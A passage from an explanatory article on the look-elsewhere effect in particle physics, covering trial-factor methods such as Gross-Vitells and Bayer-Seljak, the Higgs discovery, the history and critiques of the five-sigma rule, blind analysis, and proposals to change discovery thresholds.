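1. Simulate about 100 spectra without a signal.
2. Calculate q(m) across the range for each one, and count the upcrossings of a low level c₀, such as 0.5.
3. Take the average, ⟨N(c₀)⟩.
4. Extrapolate to c, the largest value of q(m) in the real data, and add the local p-value:

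p(global) ≈ p(local) + ⟨N(c₀)⟩ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

A hundred simulations are enough because almost every simulated curve crosses the low level several times. In their test, Gross and Vitells counted an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 upcrossings. When q was large, the global p-values they extrapolated from this average agreed closely with those from about a million full simulations.

### A worked bump search

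In a small example, Grosso and colleagues simulate 100,000 events over a range from 0 to 10, with a background that falls exponentially and a possible signal shaped like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a signal, q(m) rises through 0.5 an average of 4.6 times.

Suppose the largest value of q(m) in the data is 10. The local significance is √10, or 3.2 sigma, and the local p-value is 0.00078, about 1 in 1,300. The expected number of upcrossings at that height is 4.6 × e^(−4.75), or 0.040. Adding the local p-value gives a global p-value of about 0.041, or 1 in 25, which is 1.7 sigma. The ratio of the global to the local p-value, which physicists call the trial factor, is about 52.

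The same formula gives the following results for other excesses in this search.

| Local significance | Local p-value | Global p-value | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 0.067 | 50 | 1.5 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 0.0000317 | 0.0020 | 64 | 2.9 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 78 | 4.1 sigma |
| 6 sigma | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 92 | 5.2 sigma |

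A global significance of five sigma would require a local significance of 5.8 sigma. The correction lowers the significance by 1.5 sigma at the top of the table but by only 0.8 at the bottom, even though the trial factor is larger there, because one sigma corresponds to a larger ratio of p-values farther into the tail. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a similar figure, with three sigma globally requiring about four locally in a typical search of this kind.

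To check the Gross-Vitells method, Grosso and colleagues scanned 300,000 simulated spectra at 350 masses each. Counting directly how often the maximum exceeded 10 gave a trial factor of 50.2, and the method gave 52.1. This slight overestimate makes the corrected p-value conservative. With the same simulations, the method's statistical uncertainty was about 20 times smaller than the direct count's. A Bonferroni correction for 350 tests would have multiplied the local p-value by 350, about seven times too much.

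The tested masses have to be close enough together for the method to detect each upcrossing. In this example, a spacing of about one signal width is enough when c₀ is 0.5. If physicists test only a few widely separated masses, the tests are almost independent and Bonferroni is nearly exact, while the Gross-Vitells estimate can be too large by a factor of about two.

Corrections in real searches are similar in size. *Search for boosted diphoton resonances* (2022) reports an ATLAS search for particles with masses between 10 and 70 GeV that decay into two photons. The largest excess, at 19.4 GeV, was 3.1 sigma locally and 1.5 sigma globally. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that significant in about one in 15 such searches.

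### Signal width and significance

The trial factor depends on the assumed width of the signal. The narrower the bump, the fewer events neighbouring positions share, so q(m) fluctuates more quickly and has more upcrossings. In the worked example, halving the signal width to 0.1 would roughly double the trial factor. Two teams that assume different widths can therefore scan the same data over the same range and correctly calculate different trial factors.

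This is the basis of a popular rule of thumb. A physicist writing on the blog site Science 2.0 gives the trial factor as the range of masses divided by the width of the signal, and says it can easily be 10 or 100. For the worked example, the rule gives 10/0.2 = 50, which is close to the correct value of 52 for a 3.2-sigma excess but too low at five sigma, where the correct value is 78.

The rule falls short at high significance because the trial factor grows with the size of the excess. The expected number of upcrossings falls as e^(−z²/2), but the local p-value falls slightly faster, roughly as e^(−z²/2)/z, so their ratio grows in proportion to z. Gross and Vitells attribute this growth to the freedom to adjust the mass. After finding a fluctuation, a physicist shifts the assumed mass slightly until the bump fits best. This acts like fitting one more parameter, which matters more far out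 in the tail of the distribution.

For a signal much narrower than the range, Grosso and colleagues derive a better approximation:

trial factor ≈ 1 + κ × (range / width)

Here the width is the standard deviation of the signal, and κ is about 0.93 at three sigma, 1.2 at four and 1.5 at five. Physicists often quote the full width of a peak at half its height, which is 2.35 times the standard deviation. Using that width in the formula would give a trial factor less than half its correct value. The width of the histogram's bins doesn't matter as long as they are fine enough to show the signal.

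Even the better approximation is less accurate for broad signals. A wide bump looks partly like a change in the background, so the background fit absorbs some of it, and the rest changes faster with mass than the full bump. In the simulations, this made the trial factor up to 50% larger than the approximation. The approximation also assumes a single width, but a detector's resolution usually worsens as the mass increases.

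*The Search Budget of the BSM Resonance Program* (2026) gives a quick conversion that needs only a rough count, N, of independent positions. It subtracts 2 ln N from the square of the local significance to get the square of the global one. With N = 50, a local significance of five sigma becomes √(25 − 7.8), or 4.1 sigma, in line with the table. N can be much larger, as in a search cited by *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, which used the Fermi space telescope to look for sharp gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters and had a trial factor of around 300.

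### The Higgs boson

The Standard Model predicted how often a Higgs boson of any given mass would be produced and how it would decay, but it did not predict the mass. The 2012 discovery therefore needed a look-elsewhere correction, and both experiments used the Gross-Vitells method.

*Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reports an excess near 126 GeV in ATLAS's 2011 data, with a local significance of 2.9 sigma. The probability of an excess at least that significant arising by chance somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV was about 15%, so the excess was unremarkable. After adding data from 2012, ATLAS announced the particle in *Observation of a new particle* (2012), with a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma over the same range. In *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), CMS reported 5.0 sigma locally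 and 4.5 sigma globally over a narrower range.

| Data | Masses scanned | Local significance | Global significance | Approximate trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2011 only | 110–600 GeV | 2.9 sigma | 1 sigma | 80 |
| ATLAS, 2011 and 2012 | 110–600 GeV | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | 100 |
| ATLAS, 2011 and 2012 | 110–150 GeV | 5.9 sigma | 5.3 sigma | 30 |
| CMS, 2011 and 2012 | 110–145 GeV | 5.0 sigma | 4.5 sigma | 12 |
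| CMS, 2011 and 2012 | 115–130 GeV | 5.0 sigma | 4.6 sigma | 7 |

Trial factors calculated from rounded significances are approximate, and the table can't be used to test whether the trial factor grows with significance as predicted, because ATLAS also changed its analyses between the first two rows. The table does show why dividing the range by a single resolution would not have worked. Masses from 110 to 150 GeV make up only 8% of the ATLAS range but account for about a third of the trial factor. ATLAS searched for decays into two photons only in that part of the range, and mass can be measured very precisely in those decays, so a narrow bump could appear in many more distinct places.

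The CMS result was below five sigma globally, but it still counted as a discovery because the convention applies the threshold to the local significance. Under a global threshold of five sigma, CMS would have needed about 5.5 sigma locally. The evidence for the particle was also stronger than either experiment's global significance suggests, because the two experiments found their excesses at nearly the same mass. Once one experiment has found an excess at a particular mass, an excess at that mass in independent data needs almost no look-elsewhere correction.

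ATLAS also used the data to rule out a Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass from 111 to 122 GeV or from 131 to 559 GeV, at 95% confidence. These exclusions needed no correction for the number of masses tested, because the particle has only one mass and only the test at that mass could wrongly exclude it. In a discovery search, a fluctuation at any mass could lead physicists to wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

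### Searching in two dimensions

Some signals have more than one unknown property. In 2015, ATLAS searched for a particle decaying into two photons without assuming the particle's mass or natural width. *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) reports an excess near 750 GeV with a local significance of 3.9 sigma. The global significance was only 2.1 sigma, which means a trial factor of roughly 370. ATLAS calculated the global significance by scanning pseudo-experiments over both mass and width, as *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) describes.

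CMS had a weaker excess at about the same mass, 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma globally. But *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports that after ATLAS added the data from 2016, the largest excess between 700 and 800 GeV had a local significance of 2.3 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma. CMS saw no noticeable excess there in its new data either.

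When a search also scans over the width of a bump, the narrowest widths add most to the trial factor, because a narrow bump can appear at more distinct positions. Grosso and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smallest width on physical grounds, such as the detector's resolution, rather than for convenience.

The method of counting upcrossings needs a change in two dimensions, where q is a landscape instead of a curve. Vitells and Gross (2011), in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search*, replace the number of upcrossings with the Euler characteristic of the region where q is above c. In two dimensions, this is the number of separate islands minus the number of holes in them. At a high level the holes disappear and there is usually no island at all, so the expected Euler characteristic is close to the probability that the highest peak exceeds c:

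p(global) ≈ p(local) + e^(−c/2) × (N₁ + N₂√c)

The formula has two unknown constants, N₁ and N₂, so physicists measure the average Euler characteristic at two low levels and solve for both. The additional factor of √c makes the trial factor grow roughly as the square of the local significance, rather than linearly as in one dimension.

Vitells and Gross tried this on a simulated search for sources of neutrinos with IceCube, a detector at the South Pole. They needed only 20 simulated skies to estimate N₁ at about 33 and N₂ at about 123. With those values, a spot with q = 16, which would be four sigma if astronomers had chosen its position in advance, has a global p-value of about 0.18. The formula agreed with some 200,000 simulated searches down to the smallest p-values that the simulations could measure.

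### A trial factor from the data alone

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, estimate the trial factor without simulations. They start from the Bayesian comparison of the two hypotheses, which averages the likelihood over all the masses that seemed possible beforehand instead of taking its value at the best-fitting mass. If only a narrow band of masses fits the data well, the rest of the range contributes almost nothing, and the average is much lower than the peak. This penalty for not having known the mass grows as the range gets wider relative to the band.

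If all masses in the range were equally plausible beforehand, the penalty is

N = range / (√(2π) × σₘ)

where σₘ is the uncertainty in the mass of the observed bump. Bayer and Seljak use this N as the trial factor and calculate the global p-value as 1 − exp(−N × p(local)). A more significant bump has a better-measured mass, so σₘ shrinks and N grows in proportion to the significance, just as in the Gross-Vitells method.

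The result is still an ordinary p-value, not the probability that the particle exists. A full Bayesian comparison would also average over the possible heights of the bump, and the answer would depend on how large a signal the physicist had considered plausible. Bayer and Seljak avoid this dependence by tying the range of plausible heights to the height actually observed. They acknowledge that a strict Bayesian might object to choosing a prior after seeing the data.

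In the worked bump search, this estimate of the trial factor averaged 52, the same as the Gross-Vitells estimate. It varied by about 20% between simulated datasets because it relies on the width of a single peak, but at five sigma that changes the global significance by less than 0.1 sigma. When Grosso and colleagues applied the method to spectra without a signal, 5.1% of them had p-values below 0.05, close to the expected 5%.

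Bayer and Seljak also applied it to a map of the early universe from the Planck satellite, looking for a regular ripple of unknown frequency in the density of matter. The strongest ripple had a local significance of nearly four sigma. Its global p-value was 0.20, and an earlier method gave 0.13 for the same data. In a later release of Planck data, the global p-value was close to 1.

The method needs a smooth peak and a resolution that stays fairly constant across the range. Like the Gross-Vitells method, it also requires physicists to specify the signal's shape in advance, so neither method works directly when a machine-learning model learns from the data what to look for.

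## Why particle physics requires five sigma

The five-sigma rule began as a rough correction for searching in too many places to count exactly. In the 1960s, physicists photographed particle tracks in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. They calculated masses for every combination of particles that came out of a collision and looked for bumps in histograms of those masses. They published many bumps as new particles, and many of those particles were never seen again.

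### Rosenfeld's estimate

Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, reviewed claims of particles too exotic to consist of a quark and an antiquark. The review found no good evidence for any of them, and roughly as many published claims as chance alone would produce. The estimate of what chance would produce went as follows:

1. Physicists worldwide measured about 2 million collisions a year.
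2. The particles from one collision can be combined in many ways (17 on average for a typical collision with four visible tracks), which gave about 35 million calculated masses a year.
3. A typical published histogram had 2,500 entries, so these masses would fill about 15,000 histograms.
4. A histogram had about 40 bins, and a bump could be one, two or three bins wide. Rosenfeld guessed that each histogram offered between 10 and 100 chances for a deceptive bump, and used the lower figure.

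That makes 150,000 potential bumps a year. Multiplying by the one-sided p-values gives the number of flukes to expect.

| Threshold | Flukes a year, 10 chances per histogram | Flukes a year, 100 chances per histogram |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 200 | 2,000 |
| 4 sigma | 5 | 50 |
| 5 sigma | 0.04 | 0.4 |

At four sigma, chance would produce a false particle every few months even on the lower estimate. At five sigma, it would produce one every 23 years on the lower estimate and every two or three years on the higher one. Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". Experimenters could publish a smaller bump, but only as a call to repeat the experiment. Doubling the data multiplies the significance of a real signal by √2, so a real four-sigma bump should grow to about 5.7 sigma, while a fluke should shrink.

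Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch had written a program, GAME, that demonstrated the same point by experiment. When a physicist arrived with a four-sigma peak, Lynch drew a smooth curve through the data as if the peak were a fluke. The program generated 100 random histograms from that curve and printed the real one among them on a random page. Lynch and the physicist then asked colleagues, who often picked a fake, to choose the most surprising histogram. Symmetry's *New discovery?* describes a similar test at Berkeley, in which physicists pinned real and simulated plots to the wall of a lounge and no visitor could tell them apart.

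Chance alone doesn't fully explain why the fakes did so well. With ten chances per histogram, a set of 100 fakes should contain a true four-sigma bump only about 3% of the time. Many of the "four-sigma" peaks that people brought to Lynch were probably weaker than four sigma. Rosenfeld thought so too, and showed two GAME histograms in which an over-optimistic background curve had made ordinary fluctuations look like "4σ" and "5σ" effects.

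The rule took nearly 30 years to become standard. Dorigo (2016), in *Extraordinary Claims*, traces its adoption through the major discoveries. In 1976 a group led by Leon Lederman reported a cluster of events near 6 GeV, after calculating that chance would produce such a cluster less than 2% of the time. The particle turned out not to exist, and physicists nicknamed it "Oops-Leon". The next year the same group saw a three-sigma peak at 9.5 GeV and waited until it was far above five sigma before announcing the upsilon, which was real. In 1983 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, claimed the W boson from six events and the Z boson from four, without quoting a significance, because almost nothing else could produce such events. The top quark was the first particle for which physicists deliberately waited for five sigma. The CDF experiment at the Tevatron published a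 result of about three sigma in 1994 and called it "evidence". CDF and DZERO, another Tevatron experiment, announced the discovery a year later.

### Four reasons for a strict threshold

Lyons gives four reasons for keeping the five-sigma rule. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared as physicists collected more data, physicists can underestimate systematic uncertainties, searches cover many places where an excess could appear, and most proposed new physics is implausible to begin with. A higher threshold addresses some of these problems much better than others.

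The five-sigma threshold protects well against chance fluctuations, including those that arise from searching many places. If a bump could have appeared in 100 independent positions, a local significance of five sigma still leaves a global significance of four sigma. Calculating the trial factor for each search would be more precise, but nobody could do that for a whole field in 1968.

A higher threshold also reduces false discoveries among implausible claims, if chance is the only source of error. Suppose that one in 1,000 hypotheses is true and that tests have 80% power. At five sigma, only about 0.04% of discoveries would be false. If one in a million is true, 26% would be false, and a six-sigma threshold would reduce that to about 0.1%. But if one experiment in 1,000 has an undetected fault that can imitate the effect, such faults outnumber true one-in-a-million hypotheses by about 1,000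 to one. A stricter threshold removes only the faults whose effects are too small to reach it.

Systematic uncertainty is possible error from the instrument, the model or the method, and more data does not average it away. Lyons considers a result in which systematic uncertainty dominates and the physicists have estimated it at half its true size. For example, if the measurement differs from the prediction by 6 units and they put the uncertainty at 1 unit, they report six sigma. If the true uncertainty is 2 units, the difference is three sigma, and the p-value they reported was too small by a factor of 1.4 million.

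Underestimating the systematic uncertainty overstates a result's significance more when that uncertainty makes up a larger share of the total. If the true systematic uncertainty is twice the estimate, a six-sigma result falls to 3.8 sigma when the estimated systematic and statistical uncertainties were equal, but only to 5.9 sigma when the systematic estimate was a tenth of the statistical one. Results from large datasets are therefore more vulnerable to this error, because statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and systematic uncertainty may not.

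Physicists would have to demand ten sigma to guarantee a true five if they might have underestimated the uncertainty by a factor of two. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, reports a better suggestion from Robert Cousins, a physicist on the CMS experiment. Analysts would calculate how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to reduce the result to five sigma, and judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

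Systematic errors also need not follow a normal curve. In 1975 Matts Roos and colleagues studied 306 measurements of particle masses and lifetimes and found that large disagreements were more common than the stated uncertainties implied. If their fitted curve held at five sigma, a deviation that large would be more than 1,000 times as likely as the normal curve predicts, though Dorigo warns against extrapolating so far.

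In a post on Science 2.0, Dorigo works through a case loosely based on Carlo Rubbia's mistaken claim in 1984 to have found the top quark. Physicists expect three background events, give or take 20%, and see 17. The p-value is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, just past five sigma. If they understood the background so poorly that the uncertainty should have been 200%, the p-value is 0.025. A second experiment might not have caught the mistake, because it would have relied on the same background theory.

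### The record of the rule

The claims below include some of the best-known anomalies of the past 25 years and one discovery that held up. Where local and global significance differ, the values given are local.

| Claim | Significance | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentaquark near 1.54 GeV, CLAS, 2003 | 5.2 sigma | No peak in a larger repeat | Chance and an underestimated background |
| Pentaquark near 3.1 GeV, H1, 2004 | 6.2 sigma | Later searches did not confirm it | Not established |
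| Neutrinos faster than light, OPERA, 2011 | 6 sigma | Withdrawn | Loose cable |
| Pentaquark near 4.45 GeV, LHCb, 2015 | 12 sigma | More data confirmed it and split it into two peaks | Real |
| Two-photon excess at 750 GeV, ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 sigma | Gone in the 2016 data | Chance |
| R(K) ratio of B meson decays, LHCb, 2021 | 3.1 sigma | Now agrees with the Standard Model | Overlooked background |
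| W boson mass, CDF, 2022 | 7 sigma | Conflicts with ATLAS and CMS | Probably measurement |
| Muon magnetism, Fermilab, 2023 | 5.1 sigma | Agrees with the revised prediction | Theory |

A pentaquark is a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. Within two years, about ten experiments, including CLAS, reported seeing the first candidate, most at four or five sigma. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the groups knew what mass to look for and could adjust which data they selected until a peak appeared there. CLAS then repeated its measurement with much more data and found no peak.

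Chance alone has rarely, if ever, produced a five-sigma signal in particle physics. Soon after the Higgs discovery, Dawid wrote in *Higgs Discovery and the Look Elsewhere Effect* that no five-sigma signal in a particle experiment had ever turned out to be a fluctuation. CLAS's peak is the closest thing to a counterexample in the table, but a reanalysis with a better estimate of the background put it at only about three sigma. The 750 GeV excess was a chance fluctuation of the kind Rosenfeld had in mind, and it never came near the threshold.

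Some false results come from measurement errors rather than chance. OPERA timed neutrinos over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and found them arriving 60 nanoseconds too early. The collaboration had plenty of neutrinos and its statistics were sound, but a loose fibre-optic cable had shifted the clock, and detecting more neutrinos would not have reduced the error. LHCb measured R(K), the ratio of B meson decays that produce a kaon and two muons to those that produce a kaon and two electrons. The Standard Model predicts a ratio close to one. The measured ratio was too low until the collaboration found, in 2022, that it had been counting some other particles as electrons.

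A false signal of this kind can even pass Rosenfeld's test. In 2011 CDF found a bump near 145 GeV in the combined mass of two jets produced alongside a W boson. As Dorigo recounts on Science 2.0, its significance rose from 3.2 sigma to 4.1 after CDF increased its data by 70%, close to the 4.2 expected of a real signal. The bump came from errors in modelling the background, and the significance of such errors grows with the data just as a real signal's does. Other experiments, with different detectors and methods, found no bump.

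The W boson's mass may belong in the same category. CDF measured 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, about 76 MeV above the Standard Model prediction. ATLAS's later result disagreed with CDF's, and in 2024 CMS measured 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, close to the prediction. The CDF and CMS values differ by more than five sigma if their errors are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. New physics would not explain it either, because both experiments measured the same particle. The most likely explanation is an error in the CDF result, though nobody had identified one when CMS published. It would help to measure the mass another way. CMS Collaboration's *The W boson's simplest decay into hadrons* describes a search for W bosons that decay into just three charged hadrons (particles made of quarks), which would provide a new way to determine the mass. The Standard Model predicts that at most 1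 in 100,000 W bosons decay this way, and physicists have yet to observe one that does.

The muon discrepancy shrank because the prediction changed. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and undiscovered particles would slightly change the strength of its magnetism. When Lyons wrote in July 2023, measurement and theory differed by about four sigma. A month later, a new result from Fermilab, the laboratory near Chicago, put the measurement more than five sigma from a 2020 prediction. Part of that prediction relied on older data from collisions of electrons with positrons. Theorists have since calculated the same part directly from the theory of the strong force, and in 2025 an international group adopted the new calculations. The difference fell below one sigma, while the measured value hardly changed. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add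 Up* (2026) reports that newer calculations seem to have settled the 25-year-old puzzle, but that they conflict with other experimental results. If the new prediction is right, physicists still have to explain why the older collision data disagree with it.

A claim can reach five sigma and still be false. Dorigo lists 14 claims made between 1994 and 2015, of which eight reached five sigma or more, and four of those eight were false. The four true ones were the top quark, single top quarks, the oscillation of a type of B meson and the Higgs boson, all of which the Standard Model had predicted. The four false ones, all at about six sigma, were unexpected. Dorigo picked the list by hand, so the proportions mean little, and LHCb's pentaquark shows that a less expected particle can be real. But Dorigo gives a reason for the pattern on Science 2.0. Physicists who expect a signal watch it grow and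 announce it when it crosses five sigma, while an unexpected result that suddenly appears at six sigma is more likely to come from a large mistake.

### Blind analysis

Physicists can also strengthen a false signal through their choices, often without meaning to. In an example from Dorigo, a team expects 2,500 events and observes 2,600, an excess of two sigma. The data come from five equal running periods with 540, 520, 530, 480 and 530 events. The fourth period looks odd, so the team checks it closely and finds a fault in the detector, but it would have found one in any other period it checked as closely. Without the fourth period, there are 2,120 events where 2,000 were expected, an excess of 2.7 sigma. Even when there is no signal, dropping the lowest of five periods adds about 0.6 sigma on average.

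A blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the method is final. In a search for a bump, physicists hide the data in the region where the signal would appear and develop their selections using simulations and the data on either side. In a precision measurement, they add a secret number to the result. At the end, they reveal the hidden data or subtract the secret number, and publish whatever they find.

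The 1979 claim of free quarks, which ended after Luis Alvarez proposed a blind analysis, shows why the hidden number matters. The experimenters had to correct the charge they measured on each sphere, and they knew that a result near one third would be sensational. They could stop looking for corrections once a sphere came out at one third, and keep looking when it did not. With a random number added to each reading, they could not have known which corrections brought them closer to one third. Lyons treats the absence of further papers as evidence for the value of blinding. This is suggestive, though a group can stop publishing for other reasons.

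Blinding guards against bias but does not remove other errors. CDF added a hidden offset to its measured W mass, and the Fermilab muon experiment ran its clock at a frequency known only to two people outside the collaboration. Neither precaution could reveal a flaw in CDF's model of its detector or in the theorists' prediction.

Physicists also cannot blind a search they had not planned. In the late 1990s CDF noticed 13 unusual events where it expected about four. CDF members then examined the events' other properties, which were so odd that the members estimated a combined significance of six sigma. They had chosen the events for looking strange, so nobody could say how often chance would produce something equally strange elsewhere in the data. The collaboration argued for three years before publishing, and a dataset about 100 times larger showed no similar excess.

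### One threshold for every claim

In *Extraordinary claims*, Dorigo (2015) calls the criterion "an ad-hoc recipe with no solid foundations". Critics complain that it fails to stop spectacular errors like OPERA's and delays results nobody doubts. After 1995 the Standard Model left little doubt that top quarks could also appear singly. Physicists knew the quark's mass, so there was only one place to look, and they understood the backgrounds well. Dorigo argues on Science 2.0 that three sigma should have been enough, but the Tevatron teams waited until they had five, in 2009. Lyons makes the same argument about the recent observation of four top quarks produced together, and adds that it is unreasonable to call 5.1 sigma a discovery and 4.9 sigma not one.

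Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, replies that the automatic rule is largely a myth. Experienced physicists also consider the size of the effect, how plausible it was beforehand and the consequences of a mistake. Few believed OPERA's six-sigma result, and most were convinced of the Higgs boson before it reached five sigma. This seems right as a description of how physicists form their private opinions, but Lyons reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything below the threshold, so the rule does apply in publishing. Dorigo also sees some use in a fixed reference value, provided people remember its original purpose. Several physicists have proposed replacing or tightening the threshold.

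### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A deeper objection is that five sigma is not equally strong evidence in every experiment. The statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed the problem in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. It arises when the null hypothesis specifies an exact value, such as an effect size of zero, and the alternative allows a wide range of values.

A Bayesian compares the two by asking how well each predicted the data. The Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds in favour of the null hypothesis. Cousins derives it for a measurement with normally distributed errors:

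Bayes factor ≈ (τ / σ) × e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the significance, σ is the uncertainty of the measurement, and τ is the width of the range that the alternative allows. The exponential favours the alternative when z is large. A large ratio τ/σ favours the null hypothesis, because an alternative that spreads its probability over a wide range assigns little to any one result. As the measurement becomes more precise, σ shrinks and the ratio grows, even if z stays the same.

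Dorigo applies this to a detector that should record equal numbers of positive and negative particles. Out of a million tracks, 498,800 are positive. The two-sided p-value is 0.016, so a test at 0.05 rejects the hypothesis that the detector is unbiased. But if that hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and a biased detector is equally likely to have any share of positive tracks from 0 to 100%, the data raise the probability that the detector is unbiased to 98%. A share of 49.88% is slightly unusual for an unbiased detector, but it is even less likely if every share was equally probable.

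That example uses an extremely vague alternative and a weak result of 2.4 sigma. At three sigma, the Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis when τ is more than 90 times σ. At four sigma the ratio has to exceed 3,000, and at five sigma 270,000. Cousins gives examples from particle physics in which the ratio is large enough for a four-sigma result to favour the null. A five-sigma result usually still favours a new effect, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. If τ is 1,000 times σ, a five-sigma result multiplies the odds of a new effect by about 270. Someone who had put those odds at one in a million would still think the effect unlikely.

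The threshold should therefore rise slowly as experiments collect more data. With 100 times as much data, a result would need 5.4 sigma to give the same Bayes factor as five sigma did before.

Some statisticians dismiss the paradox because they think no null hypothesis is exactly true. Cousins answers that this may hold in the social sciences, but that physicists have good reason to think some of their null hypotheses are true to far greater precision than they can measure. Switching to Bayes factors would not resolve the problem either, because the answer depends on τ however much data comes in, and statisticians have not agreed how to choose it. Cousins would like physicists to gain more experience with Bayes factors. Meanwhile, readers can see from a published confidence interval how precise the measurement was, and can supply their own τ.

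### Theory and the local significance

Physicists also disagree about whether theory should influence how strictly they judge a result. Dawid, a philosopher of science, examines the seven months before the Higgs announcement, when the combined data from ATLAS and CMS showed an excess of nearly four sigma. Such a particle could have appeared in about 80 places, so the probability of an excess that large appearing by chance in at least one of them was about 0.25%, or less than three sigma.

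Many theorists thought this was too pessimistic. Earlier experiments, together with the Standard Model, had already limited the Higgs boson to masses between 115 and 141 GeV. Anyone who thought a Higgs boson much more likely than some other new particle could count only the 26 places in that range, which lowered the probability to 0.08%. The new data also seemed to exclude masses above 127 GeV. Counting only the 12 places that remained gave 0.04%, or 3.4 sigma.

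On the opposing view, which Dawid calls the experimentalist's position, physicists should not use a more lenient analysis to test the Higgs hypothesis just because they already believe it. This objection is much stronger against the second reduction than against the first. Earlier data had set the 141 GeV limit, so the new excess could have fallen outside it. The 127 GeV limit came from the same data as the excess and would have been different if the excess had appeared at 135 GeV, so using it makes sense only for someone already confident that the particle exists.

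Applying five sigma to the local significance avoids this argument. Lyons defends the practice partly because "elsewhere" has no unique definition, and partly because trial factors are hard to estimate when physicists use a machine-learning model to search for many kinds of signal at once. The drawback is that the rule is stricter for the muon experiment, which measures a single quantity, than for a search over a wide range. Cousins adds that some physicists now demand five sigma even after correcting for the number of places searched, and so allow for the look-elsewhere effect twice.

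## Whether particle physics should raise its threshold

Two proposals from 2026 would apply the five-sigma threshold to the global significance instead of the local one. They differ over how many tests to count. Chekanov and Weik would count every distribution that physicists examine, which puts the local threshold for a broad search above seven sigma. Grosso and colleagues would count only the tests within a single analysis and would lower the threshold for claims of effects that a known theory already predicts.

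### Seven sigma for broad searches

Physicists usually correct a bump's significance for the range of masses searched in its own spectrum, but not for the number of spectra searched. Chekanov and Weik give the example of an ATLAS search for particles that decay into two jets. The largest bump, near 1.3 TeV, had a local significance of 2.8 sigma, which fell to 0.5 sigma when ATLAS corrected for the range of masses in that spectrum. ATLAS examined three spectra in that paper and four and nine in two later ones, but none of the papers gives a significance that accounts for all its spectra.

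To estimate the missing correction, Chekanov and Weik counted the masses that physicists would naturally look at first. They took seven kinds of object: jets, jets from bottom quarks, photons, and electrons and muons of either charge. Any two of these, including two of the same kind, give a mass spectrum, which makes 28 spectra. They then simulated a search with nothing to find:

1. Start from the smoothly falling curve that ATLAS had fitted to the masses of jet pairs.
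2. Draw 28 independent random spectra from that curve.
3. Run the BumpHunter algorithm on each spectrum, allowing a bump of any width at any position.
4. Record whether any of the 28 contains a bump above a given local significance.

They ran 100 million pseudo-experiments in total, with between 1,000 and 100 million entries per spectrum. A local significance of five sigma in any of the 28 spectra corresponded to only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma globally. Chance alone would produce such a bump in one of every 160 to 390 such searches. With 280 spectra, the global significance fell to about 1.5 sigma, which means a chance bump in about one search in 15.

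Chekanov and Weik concluded that the local significance should exceed seven sigma when physicists examine more than 28 distributions. They reached this figure by fitting a curve to their results and extending it, because simulating bumps beyond six sigma would have taken too long. Their five-sigma results imply a trial factor of about 9,000 to 22,000 for 28 spectra. By a rough calculation, a global significance of five sigma then requires a local significance of 6.5 to 6.7 sigma, or 6.9 to 7.0 with ten times as many spectra. Trial factors grow with significance, which would add about 0.1 sigma to each figure. Seven sigma is therefore about right for a few hundred independent spectra and slightly too strict for 28.

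Real spectra are not independent, though, because a collision that produces many particles adds entries to several of them at once. The 280 spectra therefore amount to fewer than 280 separate searches. The simulation also gave every spectrum the same shape and left out systematic uncertainties. Chekanov and Weik call their study illustrative and warn against using it as a universal conversion rule. They would keep the local five-sigma threshold where a theory predicts a signal with definite properties at a particular mass.

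Chekanov and Weik's calculation implies that chance should have produced some excesses of 4.5 sigma or more, but neither ATLAS nor CMS has reported an unexplained one. They equate a 4.5-sigma excess in any of 28 spectra with about one sigma globally, a one-in-six chance. Scaling their five-sigma results to 4.5 sigma gives a smaller chance, between 3% and 7%. But even at 3%, a hundred sets of 28 independent spectra should have produced about three such excesses. Chekanov had earlier estimated that physicists could examine more than 50,000 two-particle spectra at the LHC, across all classes of collision. If they had examined that many independent spectra, chance should have produced between 5 and 11 excesses above five sigma.

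Chekanov and Weik suggest several explanations, including correlations between spectra, the way instrumental uncertainties distort fluctuations, and a less traditional use of blinding. Selective publication is an unlikely cause, because it would normally leave too many large excesses in the literature. If correlations are the main reason, the LHC experiments have run far fewer independent tests than the simulation assumes, which weakens the case for seven sigma.

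### Different thresholds for different claims

Grosso and colleagues offer their recommendations as starting points for discussion. Lyons, a co-author, has had doubts about a uniform threshold for more than a decade.

| Claim | Current practice | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New physics | 5 sigma local | 5 sigma global |
| A process the Standard Model predicts | 5 sigma local | 3.5 sigma global |
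| An anomaly found without a specified signal | Varies between searches | 3 sigma global to flag it, then 5 sigma global on new data |

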